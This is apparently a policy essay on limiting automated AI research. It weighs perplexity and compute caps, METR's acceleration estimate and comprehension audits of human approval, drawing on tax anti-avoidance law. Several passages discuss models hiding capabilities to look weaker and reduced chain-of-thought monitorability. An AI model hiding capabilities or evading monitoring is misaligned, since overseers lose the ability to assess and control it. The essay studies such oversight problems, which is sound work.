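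The main argument for perplexity is that models have gained many new abilities at once as their predictions have improved. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many specialised tests have become obsolete. Pachocki adds that it works however much of the research a lab has automated, so a regulator would not have to decide whether a person or an agent designed an experiment. It also reflects better algorithms, which a compute threshold does not capture. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a better basis for pacing than compute alone.

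draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning. This makes them harder to monitor, so it may also be reasonable on safety grounds to set a perplexity limit that depends on progress in monitoring.

The score has also started to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. At the newer rate, a lab could go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI acknowledges using a small amount of test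 data.

### One skill, two scores

Even an honest lab has to make choices that change its model's perplexity. Suppose two labs' models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 800. One lab's software splits the text into 1,000 tokens, so its model's loss is 0.80 per token. The other's splits it into 1,250 tokens, so its model's loss is 0.64 per token. A rule against going below 0.70 would stop the second lab but not the first.

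Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to Davidmanheim, so measuring loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that labs could easily adjust for the difference. The simplest adjustment is to divide the total loss by the number of characters. If two models each have a total loss of 800 on a 4,000-character text, both score 0.20, even if one uses more tokens.

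The choice of text is harder to standardise. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each lab measures loss on its own private code and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two labs' curves but not their heights. A lab with repetitive code would report a lower loss than one with unusual code, even if their models were equally good. An outside body could solve this by testing every model on the same unpublished text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could build such a test fairly easily.

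A lab under a perplexity limit would want a worse score. Developers normally have a reason to let test questions leak into training, because their models then look better, but here a leak would bring the lab closer to the limit. The risk is that the lab makes a capable model look weak. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter but can otherwise be very capable.

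An auditor would notice something so crude. For subtler cases, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model a little extra training to bring out abilities the lab has hidden. But they warn that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. A lab might change how it splits text into tokens, or train its model to predict several tokens at once, for good technical reasons. Even without gaming, perplexity does not always rank models correctly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more confident model will sometimes get a better perplexity score than a more accurate one.

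### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered OpenAI's proposal on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it misses much of what a lab can do to improve a model.

According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan objected that labs can shift the figure through choices about training and test format, and warned that a cap on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning. The source reproduces data in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss after pretraining, at about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capability tests.

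OpenAI's published history also shows that pretraining loss can fail to measure much of a lab's progress. Mowshowitz points out that this loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In that period OpenAI made most of its progress through training after pretraining and through models that reason at length. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss might therefore have allowed most of that progress.

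Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a perplexity cap would leave untouched. It covers 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and adjusts for differences in how they split text into tokens. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capabilities rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If the result applies to frontier labs, a perplexity cap could at best roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply directly, because labs under a cap would put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover.

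A cap also wouldn't stop labs from discovering better training methods and saving them until the limit rises. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because a temporary delay could be useful and others could improve the standard later. They want it to restrict this stored progress. According to oaoage, Kaplan would instead combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how far AI is speeding up AI research.

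### METR's estimate of AI's effect on Anthropic's research

How much AI speeds up AI research may be the most relevant of these measures for a limit on automated AI research, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic's own attempts to measure it have had problems. In its February 2026 risk report, the company used a staff survey to support its argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), which reviewed the report, found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but on the basis of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

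METR then estimated the acceleration itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from August to October, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times.

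The main public evidence is the same index on which GPT-4o and o3 scored so differently. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals did. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence of this, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

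Readers can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redactions covered Anthropic's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters for judging whether the acceleration will continue.

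Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since details of successful training methods would help competitors. But if a limit depended on this measure, the public would have to trust the regulated firm's estimate without seeing the best evidence for it. A regulator could address this by reviewing all the evidence in confidence and publishing only its finding.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But the two disagreed about an early warning threshold that Anthropic itself had written, and METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed it. This disagreement suggests that a limit should specify who decides when the measurements are ambiguous, though it doesn't establish bad faith.

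### What could serve as a floor for AI limits

The closest equivalent to the leverage ratio is a cap on a lab's total compute. It would count every chip regardless of use, so relabeling research would not help a lab comply, and a regulator could check it against purchases, rental contracts and electricity use. It would also stop a lab from diluting its research share by buying more chips for customers. But the objection to flat limits applies here too. If the invented lab with 100 units of compute faced only a ceiling of 100, it could move all 45 of its customer-serving units into capability research. The regulator would still need a separate cap on research, and the total cap would restrict harmless services as well as risky experiments. Like any absolute cap, it would also need regular tightening.

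A version of the output floor would address relabelling more directly. The lab would classify its own work, and the regulator would also make a standard count that treated every chip not serving outside customers as research. The lab's official figure could not be lower than 72.5 percent of that count. The table applies this rule to the invented lab, which starts with 45 units of capability research, 10 of risk mitigation and 45 of serving, under a cap of 35 units of research.

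| Response to the cap | Lab's own count | Standard count | Floor | Official figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 45 | 55 | 39.9 | 45 |
| Relabel 10 research units as risk mitigation | 35 | 55 | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| Really move 10 research units to risk mitigation | 35 | 55 | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| Really move 10 research units to serving | 35 | 45 | 32.6 | 35 |

The lab can no longer get under the cap by relabelling work, but it also can't do so by really shifting from capability research to safety work. It could comply by moving 7 more units of safety work to serving customers, which few legislators would want. Exempting a short list of easily checked safety work from the standard count would reduce this loss of safety work. The floor would also do nothing about research that the lab labelled as serving customers.

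Outside evaluators could measure each lab's models directly with a common test. One part could score how well a model predicts text, per character, and another could test the finished model after reinforcement learning, with its best tools and plenty of time to reason. The second part would cover most of what perplexity misses, but it would be expensive to maintain. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so evaluators would need a steady supply of harder tasks. They would also need secure access to unreleased models, and enough time to find abilities that a lab had failed to bring out or had hidden.

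An outside test can supplement the labs' own measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how much research AI performs and how the company allocates compute, and Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. A regulator could treat such figures as provisional and add a penalty like the one in the rule on trading losses. If outside testers repeatedly found a model more capable than the lab had reported, the regulator would apply a larger safety margin to the lab's next measurement.

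## Human approval in form only, and tests of substance and purpose

Outside testers can measure a model, but several proposed limits depend on what people do while the models work. According to one account, California's proposed pause targets AI that improves itself without human intervention. In 2024, a group of international scientists called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) says the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A lab could therefore satisfy such a rule by employing people to approve work they do not understand. Nobody has documented a lab doing this to escape a limit, but some people at the labs already approve AI's work without reading much of it.

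### Why a signature costs so little

Suppose a lab's agents propose 1,000 experiments a day. One employee who spends 30 seconds approving each can get through them all in a little over eight hours, and the research barely slows if the agents submit their plans a day ahead. If proper review takes an hour per experiment, the lab needs 125 reviewers working eight-hour days, or it has to run fewer experiments. A rule that requires reviewers to understand each experiment could therefore restrain the lab, but one that requires only their approval adds just one salary. The lab could avoid most of that expense too by having a manager sign a single plan that covers all 1,000 experiments.

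*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports signs that review became less thorough in public code from 224 organisations. Among changes with no detected AI use, the share formally reviewed by a second person stayed at about 80 percent between early 2024 and mid-2026, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of their early 2024 rate. For changes with detected AI use, comments fell to 36 percent of that rate. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, since a careful reader may have nothing to say. Public projects also differ from frontier labs.

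The labs' own accounts support this. Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can do all of that without understanding the work. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

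### Directors who signed what advisers had prepared

Tax courts have been deciding for more than a century whether the people who formally approve decisions are really in charge. In a 1906 case about the De Beers mining company, the House of Lords ruled that a company resides for tax purposes where its central management and control actually takes place. A British owner can therefore save tax by appointing directors abroad, but only if those directors really manage the company.

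*Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), a Court of Appeal case usually known as Wood v Holden, concerned a couple who were selling a chain of greeting card shops. On the advice of their accountants, Price Waterhouse, they had given nearly half the shares to a company in the British Virgin Islands. In July 1996 that company bought a dormant Dutch company, Eulalia, and a trust company belonging to the Dutch bank ABN AMRO became Eulalia's managing director. Five days later Eulalia agreed to buy the shares for £23.7 million, all of it lent by its new parent. In October it sold them to an outside buyer for £30.8 million. The tax authority assessed the couple for about £12.3 million. They would avoid this only if ABN AMRO was really managing Eulalia from the Netherlands.

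The first tribunal found no evidence that ABN AMRO had considered the basis for the £23.7 million price, and ruled that merely signing the papers was not management. The High Court and the Court of Appeal disagreed. Price Waterhouse had drafted the agreement and expected ABN AMRO to accept it, but nobody dictated ABN AMRO's decision, and it could have refused. Lord Justice Chadwick held that ill-informed decisions "remain management decisions".

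The tax authority won a similar dispute in the Court of Appeal, *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020). A British property group owned assets that had lost value, and wanted a bigger tax loss than the law allowed. Under a scheme devised by PwC, three new Jersey companies bought the assets for far more than they were worth, with a planned price of about £20.1 million for one property worth about £7 million. Again, the scheme worked only if the local directors were in charge.

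These directors had done more than ABN AMRO. They met four times in about a month, took legal advice, asked about stamp duty and spotted an inconsistency in the notice period. But the first tribunal found that they had treated the parent's request as an instruction, checking that the purchases were legal without ever considering whether to make them. An appeal tribunal reversed that ruling, and the Court of Appeal restored it. Lord Justice Nugee accepted the result with "very considerable reservations". In his view, the law depends on whether the directors made the decision, not on how much thought they gave it.

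In *Laerstate BV v Revenue & Customs* (2009), the judges of the First-tier Tribunal tried to distinguish making a decision from merely signing it. The owner of a Dutch company had negotiated the sale of its shares for about £258 million, while another man, by then its only director, signed the formal notices. The judges found that the director had signed when told to and lacked the minimum information anyone would need to decide. The table shows the scale they described, with equivalents at an AI lab added.

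| What the director does | Is it a decision? | Equivalent at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Signs at the marked place without looking | No | Approves a proposal without opening it |
| Knows what the document is, but lacks the minimum information needed to decide | No | Reads the title of an experiment and approves it |
| Considers whether to sign, with the minimum information but less than a reasonable director would want | Yes, an ill-informed one | Reads an agent's short summary and considers rejecting the experiment |
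| Considers whether to sign, with enough information | Yes | Studies the design and can explain its risks |

A lab would aim for the third row. Its approvals would then count as decisions under Wood v Holden, and each would take perhaps a minute. The Development Securities ruling might not help a regulator much, because it depended on a parent company giving instructions. An AI agent that proposes an experiment looks more like Price Waterhouse, an expert adviser whose draft the director is free to reject. The ruling would help more if managers had told staff to approve whatever the agents proposed.

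### American tests of substance

A substance test is a legal test that judges an arrangement by what it does rather than by its form. The best-known American example comes from Gregory v Helvering, a 1935 Supreme Court case. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another firm. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company, had the old one transfer the shares to it, and dissolved the new company within days so that the shares passed to her. She sold them for about $133,000 and claimed the lower tax on a corporate reorganisation.

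Gregory had followed every step in the statute, and the court accepted that people may lawfully reduce their taxes. But it asked whether, apart from her tax motive, she had done what the statute intended. The new company had never done any business, and she had created it only to pass on the shares. The court therefore taxed her as if she had received a dividend.

Courts later developed this into the economic substance doctrine, with mixed results for the government. In 2001, an appeals court let the computer company Compaq keep tax credits from buying shares and reselling them about an hour later, because the trades carried some risk and made a profit before tax. Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other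 than saving that tax. A taxpayer who fails either part loses the tax benefit and owes a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if they did not adequately disclose the transaction. The penalty applies even if the taxpayer relied on a lawyer's opinion.

The most closely watched recent case is Liberty Global v United States. Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, exploited a gap between the dates on which two parts of the 2017 tax law took effect (Davis Polk, *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine*). Its restructuring, called Project Soy, generated $2.4 billion of foreign earnings, for which it claimed a deduction (Covington, *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance*, 2026). The company then sued for a $110 million refund.

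The dispute was about the meaning of "relevant". Under the 2010 statute, the doctrine applies only to transactions to which it is "relevant", and Congress did not define the term. On 21 April 2026, two of three judges on the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the company. Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* reports that they found the doctrine relevant whenever a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the tax code to gain a benefit that Congress did not intend. It also reports a 40 percent penalty. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that the judges assessed the restructuring as a whole, even though some of its steps might have been ordinary business on their own.

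In June the company asked the full court to rehear the case (Bloomberg Law, *Liberty Global Wants Redo of Its $110 Million Tax Refund Appeal*, 2026). In August the dissenting judge objected in another Tenth Circuit opinion (2026) that the majority's test gives "too much deference to courts and the government". Judges usually write such opinions when their court refuses a rehearing. A refusal would leave the April ruling in place.

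Even a strong doctrine can take decades to enforce. In *Blum v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026), the Tenth Circuit rejected a couple's challenge over a $78.5 million loss from a tax shelter. The court ruled in November, 27 years after the 1999 tax year in dispute.

### Ramsay and Britain's general anti-avoidance rule

British courts started from a more permissive principle. In the Duke of Westminster's case of 1936, the House of Lords held that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as the law allows. The Lords narrowed that principle in W.T. Ramsay v Inland Revenue Commissioners in 1981. A farming company with a taxable gain had bought a ready-made scheme to produce a loss. It made two equal loans at 11 percent interest, then raised the rate on one to 22 percent and cut the other to zero. The first loan gained value, supposedly tax-free, while the scheme produced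 a matching loss for the company to deduct. The judges considered the steps together and found that the company had lost nothing beyond the cost of the scheme.

Three years later, in Furniss v Dawson, the House of Lords disregarded a step that had no commercial purpose in a planned series of transactions. But taxpayers later won some important cases. In MacNiven v Westmoreland (2001), a pension fund lent money to a company it owned so that the company could pay the fund overdue interest and claim a tax loss. The money returned to the fund, but the judges decided that the company had "paid" the interest in the ordinary legal sense. *Defining Taxpayer Responsibility* (Freedman, 2004) explains that Lord Hoffmann denied that courts had the constitutional authority to add their own anti-avoidance rule. In his view, their job was to interpret what Parliament had written.

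In 2016 the Supreme Court interpreted another word, "restricted", more broadly. The bank UBS had paid bonuses in shares that it described as "restricted", a category with favourable tax treatment. Employees would have to give up their shares at a discount if London's main share index rose past a set level within three weeks, which was unlikely. The judges held that a restriction had to serve a genuine business purpose, so this one did not count. Drafters of AI rules should specify what "approval" means, because a court could read it like "paid", so that any signature is enough, or like "restricted", so that the approval must have a real purpose.

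Purposive reading also has limits. In 2011 a taxpayer named Mayes won in the Court of Appeal with an artificial scheme involving life insurance policies, because the legislation set out a mechanical calculation and the judges could find no purpose in it that would defeat the scheme. Later that year, a government-commissioned study cited the case in support of a general anti-avoidance rule, a law that cancels the benefit of arrangements that defeat the purpose of other rules. Parliament passed one in 2013.

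The British rule covers arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose, but only if they are abusive. An arrangement is abusive if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action, given the purpose of the tax law and any contrived steps. This test deliberately favours taxpayers where sensible people disagree. HMRC must prove its case, and before cancelling the advantage it must consult an independent advisory panel, whose members come mostly from outside government. A court doesn't have to follow the panel's opinion but must take it into account. Since 2016, taxpayers who lose have faced a penalty of 60 percent of the tax at stake.

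The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, concerned a company that rewarded people with gold. They quickly sold the gold for cash and took on an obligation to pay a trust the same value in the distant future, which supposedly meant that they had gained nothing. The panel found the steps abnormal and contrived, and said that this was not a reasonable course of action. It has sided with HMRC in nearly all of its published opinions since. This may be because the rule works well, or because HMRC chooses which cases to send and has little reason to send weak ones. Few cases have reached the courts, so it is hard to tell how many schemes the rule has deterred.

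### The argument over vague standards

The legal scholars David Weisbach and John Braithwaite both argue that detailed rules don't always give more certainty than broad principles. Weisbach points out that a detailed rule usually suits common transactions but gets some rare ones wrong. This does little harm in most areas of law, but tax advisers search for those rare transactions and make them common. Legislators then add more rules, which makes the law harder to understand. Braithwaite accepts that detailed rules work well for simple, stable activities, but he thinks principles give more certainty for complex activities that change quickly and involve a lot of money. Picciotto supports Braithwaite's proposal to combine a broad principle with detailed rules that serve as examples and aren't meant to cover everything.

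Critics reply that firms need to know what the law requires before they act. Davis Polk complains that the Liberty Global ruling gives no meaningful guidance on when the doctrine applies. Bloomberg Law's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) reports that Tyler Martinez, a lawyer at a taxpayers' group, expects the tax authority to use it more aggressively. Uncertainty also costs honest firms money. Covington tells clients that the ruling affects how they should evaluate legal opinions, decide what to disclose and prepare to defend themselves in an audit. However, Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) calls the company's steps "farcical" and argues that the majority was right.

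Freedman takes a third position, arguing that certainty is the wrong test for a general principle. Judges already have to deal with artificial schemes, and they risk exceeding their authority when they do. A principle enacted by the legislature gives them the authority to deal with them and tells company directors what their duty is. On this view, the uncertainty is acceptable if advisory panels, guidance and appeals limit it.

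AI research changes quickly, so it fits Braithwaite's description of an area suited to principles. There are also so few labs that a regulator could answer their questions in advance, which would give an honest lab much of the certainty that critics want. Official discretion is a more serious worry, because an agency with a vague power over a handful of politically prominent companies could use it to punish one that the government dislikes. An independent panel like Britain's would reduce that danger if it published its reasons, though it would have to decide cases within weeks.

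### A purpose clause, tested on two cases

A court can enforce a rule's purpose only if it can tell when a lab has defeated that purpose. "Slowing AI progress" would be a poor choice, because any clever experiment would defeat it and a judge could not say how slow is slow enough. Keeping people in control of the research is more workable, since a judge can hear evidence about what particular people knew and could have stopped. This purpose would suit a rule on human approval, while a cap on compute share would need its own clause about the amount of research. The following draft is for an approval rule.

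> This rule is meant to ensure that people understand automated AI research, and can stop it, before a developer uses the results to build a more capable system. A person approves research only if they know its aim and main risks, have considered whether it should go ahead, and are free to refuse. The regulator may disregard an arrangement if the developer made it mainly to satisfy the wording of this rule and it does not improve anyone's understanding of the research or ability to stop it.

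In the first example, agents at an honest lab propose 40 experiments on a new training method. Two researchers spend four hours each reviewing the plan, reject six experiments, change five and approve the rest as a batch. That averages 12 minutes per experiment, and the agents will do nearly all the remaining work. These approvals should pass, because the researchers know what the experiments are for and have shown that they can refuse. If the lab had hired one of the two solely because of the law, the arrangement's main purpose would be to satisfy the rule. The regulator still could not disregard it, because the extra reviewer improved the lab's understanding of the research. If the clause let the regulator disregard arrangements because of their purpose alone, it would penalise ordinary compliance.

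Suppose another lab divides a programme of 4,000 experiments into 4,000 tickets. Contractors see one sentence about each, written by an agent, and approve a ticket every 20 seconds. They lose pay if they fall behind, and in three months they reject nothing. Approving the whole programme takes them about 22 hours in total. A named person has approved each experiment, so the lab meets a rule that requires only explicit human approval. But it fails the draft clause, because the contractors don't know the main risks and aren't really free to refuse. The absence of rejections would not be enough to prove this, since good proposals deserve approval. A regulator would have stronger evidence if it slipped in a few badly flawed proposals and the contractors approved those too.

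In a harder case, which is already common, a researcher relies on one copy of a model to read what another has produced. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, says that staff there now have little choice but to do this. The researcher may understand the work well or may be badly misled, and the draft clause would not settle which. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. A legislature could attach that as an example, along with the two cases above, as Braithwaite suggests for tax.

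The clause also needs a different remedy, because a regulator can't undo research the way a tax authority collects unpaid tax. The regulator could forbid the lab to use the results in training or further research until people had reviewed them properly. At an hour per experiment, 25 reviewers would need four weeks to review all 4,000. But the lab would have needed the same 4,000 hours to comply in the first place, so it would lose little by trying the scheme. The American and British rules add penalties for this reason, and an AI rule would need one too.

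### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to gather the evidence that such a clause would require. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it, as in an oral examination. The session might last 90 minutes, and staff would get too little notice to learn the work from scratch. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions.

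At least one person on the team must be able to explain each important part of the work. The auditors expect a thorough understanding of its design, code and process, and good familiarity with its results. They don't expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does when no one in the field can. They also look for evidence that this understanding existed when the team approved the work. The first tribunal wanted similar evidence from ABN AMRO and could not find it. The auditors assess the whole contribution, even if it took hundreds of agent runs, so the lab with 4,000 tickets would gain nothing by dividing its programme.

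The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the lab must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything and force the lab to withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal, and the lab may not discipline them for a poor result. If the team does not meet the auditors within the time allowed, the work stays on hold until they meet.

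As with spot checks for relabelled work, a small random sample would reliably reveal only a widespread problem. If a quarter of a lab's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, so auditors would also have to choose some projects by risk.

No lab has tried the scheme, and Bodkin and colleagues call the grading standards immature. The auditors would need as much expertise as the researchers, and few such people work outside the labs. Many of those who do depend on the labs for access or income, which could make them reluctant to fail anyone. A secret project could escape the audits, though one that used a lot of compute would be hard to hide. Teams might also cram for the audits or rehearse their answers. A lab could even assign one well-briefed employee to each project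 to answer the auditors, while everyone else approved the agents' work without reading it. The lab would pass, and arguably should, if that employee really understood the project and had the power to stop it. The auditors would have to check that power separately, because someone who can explain an experiment in detail may still have no say in whether it runs.

Comprehension audits also wouldn't limit the pace of research directly. A few capable people who understand their work could direct thousands of agents, pass every audit and improve the lab's models very quickly. A legislature that wanted to slow the research itself would still need a cap or a delay.

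## Disclosure of schemes and inspectors inside the firm

A cap or a delay works only if the regulator soon learns how labs are responding to it, because no penalty can undo research they have already done. To get earlier warning, tax authorities have tried making advisers report new schemes, and bank regulators have tried stationing examiners inside the largest banks. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies, although with far weaker powers than bank examiners have.

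### Making advisers report what they sell

British tax inspectors used to learn of many avoidance schemes from tax returns, which could arrive more than a year after clients first used the schemes. In 2004 Parliament created the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) regime. It requires a scheme's promoter, usually the firm that designs or sells it, to describe it to the tax authority within five working days of offering it to clients. The authority issues a reference number, which clients must put on their tax returns. Officials can therefore learn how a scheme works before most people have used it, and later identify its users.

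Promoters must report a scheme if a tax advantage is one of its main benefits and the scheme has at least one "hallmark", a feature typical of avoidance. Hallmarks include a promoter's wish to keep the scheme secret from competitors or HMRC, an unusually high fee that clients would pay for the tax saving, and standard documents that need little tailoring. A scheme can have these hallmarks whether or not it would succeed in court, so a promoter can report it without admitting anything.

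At first, a promoter who failed to report a scheme risked a penalty of £5,000, plus up to £600 a day if the failure continued. These sums were small for a firm earning millions from a scheme, and Parliament later let a tribunal impose up to £1 million. Since 2017, advisers who enable an abusive scheme that HMRC defeats have also risked a penalty equal to their fees from it.

Early reports let the government act quickly. In December 2004, four months after the regime began, the minister Dawn Primarolo announced that the government would close schemes for avoiding tax on pay, with effect from that day where necessary. Promoters could no longer rely on a scheme working until a law was passed. An AI regulator could copy this by announcing that a relabelled activity would count toward the limit from the day of the announcement, even if the detailed rule took months to write.

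The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported in 2012 that HMRC had received disclosures of more than 2,300 schemes since 2004. HMRC was still learning of more than 100 new schemes a year and had about 41,000 open cases involving individuals and small firms. New disclosures later fell well below 100 a year. HMRC estimated the tax lost to avoidance at about £5 billion a year around 2010 and about £1.7 billion in 2018-19, and its estimates since have stayed below £2 billion. The size of the fall is uncertain because HMRC has revised its methods.

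Disclosure probably doesn't account for most of the fall in losses, because they were still high six years after the regime began. Parliament then added a general anti-avoidance rule in 2013 and, in 2014, a power to demand disputed tax up front from people who had used disclosed schemes. That power removed much of the reward for dragging out a dispute, and HMRC could use the reference numbers to identify whom to bill. The auditors did credit disclosure with helping HMRC to change the law and with making the large accounting firms less active in the market. But disclosures can also fall because promoters stop reporting, as some of those who stayed in the business did.

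### Reportable transactions in the United States

American law requires a company that takes part in a reportable transaction to describe it on a form with its tax return. A "material advisor", someone who earns more than a set amount from helping with the transaction, must file a separate report. That amount is usually $250,000 for advice on a company's transaction and much lower for the most suspect kinds of transaction.

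Those are the listed transactions, which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has publicly identified as tax avoidance. The IRS can also name "transactions of interest", which it suspects are tax avoidance but doesn't yet know enough about to list. Other triggers don't require a judgement about motive. A company must report a transaction that produced a tax loss of at least $10 million in one year, or one for which the adviser insisted on confidentiality or promised to refund its fee if the tax benefit failed.

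Under a law passed in 2004, an adviser who doesn't report a scheme owes $50,000. For a listed transaction, the penalty is the greater of $200,000 or half the adviser's income from it, or 75 percent of that income if the failure was intentional. An adviser who sold such a scheme to 20 companies for $1 million each without reporting it would owe $10 million. If the failure was intentional, the adviser would owe $15 million and keep $5 million. Advisers must also keep lists of their clients, and they owe $10,000 a day if they don't hand over a list within 20 business days of a request.

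The IRS could name schemes quickly by issuing notices. In 2022 a federal appeals court set aside one of these notices, issued 15 years earlier, because the agency had not first asked for public comments. A legislature that wanted an AI regulator to list structuring moves within days would have to explicitly let it do so without asking for comments first.

### Why public companies gave up tax shelters

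Morse's *The How and Why of the New Public Corporation Tax Shelter Compliance* gives three reasons why American public companies had largely stopped buying marketed tax shelters by the mid-2000s. One is that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron collapsed, brought more people into tax decisions. Before the Act, a company's tax director and a promoter sometimes agreed on a shelter without other advice, and the promoter was often the firm that audited the company's accounts. Afterwards, many companies took tax planning advice from a firm other than their auditor, and an auditor also checked how the tax department reached its decisions. A typical decision then involved at least four specialists from three firms, which made it harder for one person to control what the others knew.

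Executives and advisers had also come to fear prosecution and bad publicity. In a survey of tax directors at America's 500 largest companies, 83 percent of the 123 who replied ranked avoiding an error in the accounts among their top two priorities. The government had published a clear list of transactions it considered unacceptable, so cautious companies had little room to dispute which ones to avoid.

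Morse relies on surveys and practitioners' comments, which can't show how much each cause contributed. The change was also narrow, and Morse thought it might not last. Companies went on using offshore structures and other creative planning. For less clear-cut avoidance, Morse favours a more cooperative approach. The same division probably applies to AI labs. A regulator could list the renting of chips to an affiliate that does the lab's own research, but it would have to talk with the lab about an experiment that serves both safety and capability.

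If a research manager alone decides what counts as risk mitigation, nobody else may notice if the label was chosen for convenience. A rule inspired by Sarbanes-Oxley could also require that a named executive sign the classification and that the finance department, the safety team and an outside evaluator all see the same one.

### Examiners who work at the bank

The largest American banks have government examiners assigned to them all year, and many of these examiners have worked in the banks' own offices. By law, an examiner of a national bank can look into all its affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. The bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their agency can fine the bank, remove its managers or order it to stop a practice. The public sees little of this work because examination reports are confidential,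 and even the bank may not publish them.

These powers don't guarantee that examiners notice a problem or act on it. The OCC, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan when the bank's trading unit broke its risk limits and adopted a model that made its risk look lower. The 2013 Senate investigation found that the bank had sent the OCC routine reports showing the breaches, and that the agency did not follow up. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded that its staff had found many of the weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

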